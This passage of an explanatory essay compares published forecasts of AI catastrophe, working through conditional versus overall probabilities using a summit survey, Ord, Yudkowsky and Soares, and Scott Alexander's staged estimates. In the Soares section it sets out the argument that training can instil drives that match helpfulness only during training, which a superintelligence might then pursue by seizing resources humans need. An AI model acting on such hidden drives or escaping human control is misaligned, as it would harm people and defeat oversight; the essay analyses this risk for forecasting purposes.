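Unlike medians, means can be divided in this way. The result is an average that gives more weight to respondents who think arrival is likely. The random assignment also helps, because the researchers who gave dates and those who gave risks were samples of the same group.

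The summit figure is still almost twice the researchers' if we use the earlier dates, but only about a fifth higher if we use the later ones. Expected arrival dates could therefore explain a small part of the gap or most of it, depending on which of two nearly identical questions about automation we use. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the summit question's broader outcome, which includes catastrophes unrelated to AI.

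### Do people who expect AGI sooner see more risk?

At the summit, people who expected AGI later tended slightly to give lower risk estimates. The correlation between the year in which a person gave AGI a 50% chance and their risk estimate was −0.25. A person whose date was one standard deviation later than average typically gave a risk about 6 percentage points lower. Dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

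The 2100 deadline can't explain much of this pattern, because every attendee's 50% date was at least 55 years before 2100. Some attendees may think early AGI is more dangerous, as Lifland did when he estimated the risk for each period separately. Others may be pessimistic about both when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

Selection could also have hidden a stronger relationship between timelines and risk estimates. People who expect AGI in the 2040s have less reason to work on AI safety now unless they think the danger is very high. If only the especially worried among them attended the summit, attendees with late timelines would give higher risk estimates than experts with similar timelines generally do.

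### When AGI by 2100 is nearly certain

Short timelines make one common ambiguity almost harmless. As the chance of AGI by 2100 approaches 100%, "catastrophe by 2100" and "catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by 2100" become nearly the same estimate. From the law of total probability, the difference between them is

P(D|A) − P(D) = P(not A) × [P(D|A) − P(D|not A)]

where D is a catastrophe by 2100 and A is AGI by 2100. The first factor on the right shrinks towards zero as AGI becomes more certain. Leaving out any risk in a world without AGI, a figure of 25% converts as follows:

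| Chance of AGI by 2100 | If 25% is the risk given AGI, the overall risk is | If 25% is the overall risk, the risk given AGI is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 98% | 24.5% | 25.5% |

If the probability of AGI is 50%, a reader who doesn't know whether an estimate is conditional on AGI could be wrong by a factor of two. If the probability is 98%, the error is half a percentage point. Some risk in a world without AGI would make these differences smaller, as long as it was lower than the risk with AGI.

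Forecasters who are nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2100 can still disagree about how likely it is by 2036, so their ten-year estimates of catastrophe risk may differ. The four hypothetical forecasters below agree that AGI brings a 25% risk of catastrophe by 2100, whenever it arrives, and that if it arrives by 2036, half of that risk falls before the end of 2036.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2036 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
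|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 40% | 50% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Jon | 30% | 80% | 3.8% | 20% |
| Kavya | 20% | 98% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| Liam | 75% | 98% | 9.4% | 24.5% |

Kavya and Liam give the same figure for 2100, with or without the condition, but Liam's ten-year figure is almost four times Kavya's. Ines, who thinks AGI will probably come soon or not at all, sees twice as much risk as Kavya over the next ten years and about half as much over the century. Given AGI by 2036, all four would put the risk by that year at 12.5%, which is close to Liam's unconditional ten-year figure and five times Kavya's.

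The summit organisers did not ask for a ten-year figure. One AI safety researcher who commented on the results put AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, which is higher than the median attendee's estimate of the risk for the rest of the century. The researcher mostly accepted a colleague's estimate that, if AI takes over, there is a 25% chance of human extinction within the following 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance that AI takes over in the next ten years and humans then go extinct, though the extinction could come as late as the 2330s.

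### Whose figures converge?

A forecaster with an early median date for AGI may not be nearly certain that it will arrive by 2100, because they may also think it could take very long if it doesn't come soon. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165. Both are known for predicting fast progress, but they gave superintelligence more than a 10% chance of arriving after 2100 or never. The summit organisers asked attendees only for the dates by which AGI had a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving, so the 98% used for them above may be too high.

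The expert panel in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* was slower still, with its median of 80% for AGI by 2100. The last column below gives the most that a person's overall figure for 2100 could be multiplied by to get their figure given arrival:

| Forecast | Chance of arrival by 2100 | Multiply by at most |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023: every occupation | under 50% | over 2 |
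| AI researchers, 2023: every task | just under 80% | about 1.3 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026: AGI | 80% | 1.25 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, January 2026: superintelligence | under 90% | over 1.1 |
| Anyone who gives 98% | 98% | 1.02 |

For most of the 2026 forecasts in the table, leaving out the condition changes a figure for 2100 by roughly a quarter or less, which is small compared with the difference between the researchers' mean and the summit's. But individuals within each group disagree widely, so the change is not small for everyone. When Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, the median chance of full automation by 2103 was 80%, but the middle half of researchers ranged from 25% to 100%. For the quarter of researchers at 25% or below, the risk given automation could be at least four times the overall risk, while for the quarter at 100% the two figures would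 be identical.

An estimate can also depend on conditions other than the AI's arrival. In September 2026 Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, said he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it "without more robust alignment". According to Axios, he added that most people could then die. To turn this into an overall probability, someone who is sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2100 would still have to estimate how likely developers are to build it before alignment improves.

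## "If anyone builds it" beside one in ten this century

Christiano's warning assumes that developers build superintelligence before they get much better at alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim with a similar condition in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next hundred years. Ord's estimate is less far from Yudkowsky and Soares's claim than it looks, because only their claim assumes that somebody builds superintelligence.

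### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, Soares said that building superhuman AI any time soon would be "a death sentence" if people used "anything remotely like modern methods" and understood AI about as poorly as they do now. The book's central claim has the same two conditions, applies to any builder, and includes no percentage. Soares rejects the view that the risk is tiny and deserves attention only because the stakes are high. Public lists put Yudkowsky's estimate above 95%, so the calculations below use 95%.

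The argument starts from how developers make modern AI, adjusting a huge set of numbers until the system performs well without knowing how it works inside. Training it to be helpful may produce drives that coincide with helpfulness only during training. Soares compares this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat well but now leads people to fast food. A far more intelligent system could pursue its odd drives on a large scale. More energy and materials help with almost any goal, so it would take the resources that people need, and people would die as a side effect.

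Soares thinks that people could in principle build a safe superintelligence. He would have a little hope if they had 30 years and used the time to make some humans smart enough to solve the problem. He also suspects that superintelligence will require another breakthrough beyond large language models. The book's claim might still apply after that breakthrough, because developers might understand the new technique just as poorly. Hubinger, whose ten-year figure is only "over 10%", shares part of this worry. According to Axios, he said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

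Soares has also made unconditional forecasts. When Clearer Thinking's host asked whether he feared that AI would kill him and everyone he loves, he said he expected it to. Yet in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), he said he was not there to say we are going to die, but to urge countries to come together and not build such machines. The statements are compatible because his forecast includes a guess about whether people will act on his warning. He says most of his hope comes from humanity backing off, so he must think humanity probably won't.

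One of these forecasts has a rough date. RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) reports Soares's view that someone born today is probably more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. If the death must come before graduation, and few children miss graduation for other reasons, this implies a chance of about 50% or more that AI kills that person by 2043. If the risk given superintelligence is 95%, and weaker AI causes no deaths, the chance that someone builds superintelligence by then must be at least about 53%. This fits Soares's remark to Bateman that superintelligence probably won't take 20 years.

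### Yudkowsky's objection to p(doom)

Yudkowsky dislikes the term p(doom), although many people associate it with him. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he lists his reasons. The first is that people should want "action-conditional doom", the probability of doom given what people do. An unconditional figure mixes the danger of superintelligence with a forecast of whether anyone will stop its development.

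Suppose Maya and Noah both put the risk of AI catastrophe this century at 10%. Maya thinks superintelligence would be 95% likely to cause a catastrophe, but she expects governments to ban it, leaving only a 10.5% chance that anyone builds it. Noah is certain that someone will build it but thinks it would be only 10% likely to cause one. If the ban fails and superintelligence is certain to be built, Maya's estimate rises to 95% while Noah's stays at 10%. A legislator who voted against the ban because Maya's estimate was only 10% would be overlooking that her estimate is low because she expects the ban.

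Yudkowsky also complains that people with the same number can have very different models of the problem, that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that the number works socially like an astrological sign. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction.

That question has problems too. One commenter asks whose policy it means, and another asks whether a policy "prevents" extinction if it leaves a 10% risk, or only if it leaves 1% or none. Answering the second commenter requires a probability of extinction under the policy, which is a conditional p(doom).

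Yudkowsky has himself forecast what people will do. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his post from April Fool's Day 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which he called it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. A reader of the later thread suggested that this post, which described success in log-odds, had helped start people exchanging p(doom) figures. Yudkowsky replied that the post was about fighting to change the odds and never gave an absolute number.

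The forum post suggests asking for at least two figures, one for the risk if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques and one for the risk all things considered. A commenter objects that developers will use the techniques of their own time, so the first figure could greatly overstate the risk, and that people will quote it as a forecast anyway. The objection is reasonable and also affects the comparison with Ord.

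### Does the condition explain the gap with Ord?

Ord's 10% covers any existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, including a permanent loss of control that people survive. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that everyone dies. Ord's figure for extinction alone can't be higher than 10%, so matching the definitions could only widen the gap.

In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord split the 10% into two parts. He gave about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity keeps control of its future through the transition. That leaves about a 20% risk if superintelligence is created, and 0.50 × 0.20 gives the 10%.

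By the ceiling rule, a person who puts the risk at 10% overall and 95% given superintelligence can give superintelligence at most a 10.5% chance of arriving in that period (0.10 / 0.95). Ord's chance is almost five times as high. The table shows the highest risk given superintelligence that is consistent with 10% overall:

| Chance of superintelligence within the period | Highest risk given superintelligence |
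|---|---|
| 10.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% (Ord) | 20% |
| 90% | 11% |

Putting both claims on the same condition reduces the gap from 85 percentage points to 75. As the last row shows, people who still quote Ord's 10% but now think superintelligence is very likely this century imply that it is about half as dangerous as Ord thought. If they share his 20% conditional estimate, their overall figure should be 18%.

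The assumption about present methods could explain more. Ord's 20% averages over everything that might happen in a century, including superintelligence built in the 2080s after decades of safety research. It also allows for serious work on the problem. McAleese, citing Ord's book, points out that the 10% already assumes significant effort to reduce the risk, and thinks the figure would be far higher without that effort.

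Suppose Ord agreed about the 95% risk from present methods but thought every other route to superintelligence was safe. He would then have to expect people to use present methods in 21% of the cases in which they build it (0.20 / 0.95). If the other routes carried a 10% risk, the share would be 12%. In 2020 it was reasonable to think that methods would probably change a great deal before anyone built superintelligence. Someone who expects it within a few years would find that harder to believe.

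McAleese called Ord's estimate of 10% for the century reasonable, but put the risk at 50% if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, and perhaps 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work beforehand.

We would therefore need to compare the book's claim with the risk Ord would assign to superintelligence built soon with present methods, which we can't derive from his 10% and 20%. The gap would be 35 points if that risk were 60%, and 75 points if it were still 20%.

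Soares's unconditional forecast implies a risk of about 50% or more by 2043, while Ord gave 10% for a period ending around 2120. Even if Ord had been certain that superintelligence would arrive, his figure would have risen only to 20%, assuming that certainty didn't change how dangerous he thought it would be. The rest of the difference must come from how dangerous each of them thinks superintelligence would be, including how well they expect people to prepare for it.

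### AGI and superintelligence as separate conditions

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about superintelligence, whereas many of the estimates in earlier sections assume only AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% risk of catastrophe by 2100 given superintelligence, a 70% chance that superintelligence follows AGI by then, and a 5% risk if it doesn't. The risk given AGI is

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 43.5%

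A person who says "43.5% given AGI" and one who says "60% given superintelligence" may therefore agree completely. Someone who says "43.5% given superintelligence" is more optimistic than either. With the same 70% and 5%, their estimate given AGI would be 32%.

The difference depends on how long superintelligence takes to follow AGI. In a 2014 survey that McAleese cites, the median expert gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30. If we replace the 70% with these chances, keep the 5%, and assume that any catastrophe follows superintelligence at once, the risk is about 11% within two years of AGI and 46% within 30. So a forecaster who thinks superintelligence is equally dangerous in both cases can give a risk "shortly after AGI" that is less than a quarter of the longer-run figure.

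A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread thinks that the leap from AGI to superintelligence is short and that nobody can reliably align superintelligence, and regards the central question as whether anyone builds it. A short leap does make the distinction between AGI and superintelligence unimportant. In the worked case, raising the 70% to 100% makes both conditional figures 60%.

But a fast leap doesn't remove the difference between a conditional and an overall figure. If the risk is 60% given AGI and zero without it, a 50% chance that anyone builds AGI makes the overall risk 30%. The commenter thinks whether development can be stopped depends on how hard AGI is to build. If it needs far more computing power than today's largest models, the United States and China might be able to enforce a worldwide halt. If a training run costing less than $50 million is enough, perhaps no policy could prevent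 AGI, and the conditional and overall figures would be close.

### Scott Alexander's stages

Scott Alexander gives most of these quantities separately. *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The later stages include a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

| Stage | Alexander's estimate |
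|---|---|
| From AGI to AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% within 1 year, 50% within 4, 75% within 10 |
| From AGI to AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 25% within 2 years, 50% within 10, 75% within 50 |
| From AGI to the point of no return | 25% within 3 years, 50% within 10, 75% within 50 |
| The first AIs past that point want to eliminate humanity | 20% |
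| If they don't eliminate humanity, its potential is permanently curtailed in some other way | 30% |

The first two rows show why "given superintelligence" also needs a definition. A forecaster could reasonably use the term for AI that outdoes every human genius or for AI that could compress a century of progress into a year. On Alexander's dates, the first will probably arrive several years before the second.

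The last two rows combine to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%, if AIs that want to eliminate humanity succeed. Alexander's stated p(doom) is 20%, so it seems to count only the first of the two outcomes. That makes it too narrow to compare with Ord's 10%, which includes a loss of control that people survive. The 44% is too broad because it also includes nuclear war before superintelligence and AI that faithfully serves a brutal regime.

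The stages also give a rough estimate of the risk by 2045. If the gap between AGI and the point of no return is the same length whenever AGI arrives, and the probabilities are spread evenly between the dates Alexander gives, AI has about a 35% chance of passing the point of no return by then. The chance that it does so by 2045 and wants to eliminate humanity is 0.35 × 0.20, or about 7%.

Those dates assume that no international pause happens. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed all the risk, his 20% would fall to 12%. He leaves it at 20% for two main reasons:

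- Pauses are more likely in worlds that are already safer, with slower progress and more warning.
- A pause mostly delays the danger, and a p(doom) with no deadline gives no credit for delay.

Delay would lower an estimate that had an end date. Alexander thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. If pauses always pushed the point of no return past 2045 and were equally likely in every kind of world, the 7% would fall to about 4%.

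His rounding hides another difference. He thinks his figure is a few points above 20% if there is no pause and a few points below when he allows for the possibility of one. If those figures were 23% and 18%, the risk given a pause would be between 10% and 11%, less than half the risk without one. But that comparison would exaggerate the effect of a pause, because some of the difference comes from the kind of world in which governments agree to pause.

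### Learning that someone built it and deciding to build it

Alexander makes a related distinction about negotiations. He gives a 15% chance that talks with China would produce a good pause if the US government decided today that it wanted one. He imagines the Trump administration changing its mind by magic and sets aside the worlds where it really does, because those would be full of alarming incidents that could make the talks more likely to succeed.

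The same distinction applies to superintelligence. If we learn that someone has built it, we also learn that any attempts to stop them failed. This is evidence that governments are weak or companies reckless, and such a world is probably worse at safety too. We get no such evidence from considering what would happen if people decided to build it.

Imagine two kinds of world that are equally likely:

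| | Chance that someone builds superintelligence | Risk of catastrophe if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Careful world | 20% | 20% |
| Reckless world | 80% | 80% |

Someone builds superintelligence in half of all cases, and four fifths of those cases are in the reckless world. A person who learns only that superintelligence exists should therefore put the risk at 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80, or 68%. If the decision to build didn't depend on which world it is and left the level of care unchanged, the risk would be the average of 20% and 80%, or 50%. If there is no danger without superintelligence, the overall risk before anyone knows whether it will exist is 34%.

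The effect reverses if developers build superintelligence only after strong evidence that it is safe. News that they have gone ahead is then reassuring, and forcing them to build it before they have that evidence would be more dangerous than letting them decide when to proceed.

Ord's 20% is the first kind of figure, because it includes whatever people do about safety before the transition. A company can't treat it as the risk of starting to build superintelligence today. The same caution would apply to Irving's 50%, which is conditional on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares address the decision directly, and on their view the distinction matters little, because if present methods bring a risk of about 95% in almost every kind of world, learning which kind we live in can hardly change the estimate.

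### Why planners still need an overall figure

Most people have almost no influence over whether anyone builds superintelligence, so someone deciding how much to save for retirement needs the overall probability of catastrophe, including a forecast of what governments and companies will do. A foundation dividing its money between AI and pandemics needs the same probability. McAleese says one advantage of Ord's 10% estimate is that Ord also estimated many other existential risks, so readers can compare their sizes. A figure that assumes someone builds superintelligence would make the risk from AI look too large in that comparison.

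One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread similarly says it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate of AI takeover when discussing the risk. Another distrusts calculations with such numbers, because a probability summarizes someone's thinking but shows little of how they reached it. That is a good reason to ignore small differences, but a weaker objection to the comparison with Ord, who gave superintelligence about a 50% chance, far above the 10.5% needed to reconcile the two claims.

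Planners who can influence the outcome also need conditional figures. Suppose a campaign would lower the chance that anyone builds superintelligence from 60% to 59%. That would lower the overall risk of catastrophe by 0.95 percentage points if the risk in the cases it prevents is 95%, but by only 0.2 points if the risk in those cases is 20%. The relevant risk is specific to the cases the campaign would prevent, and people may be more careful in those cases than in ones where someone would build superintelligence regardless.
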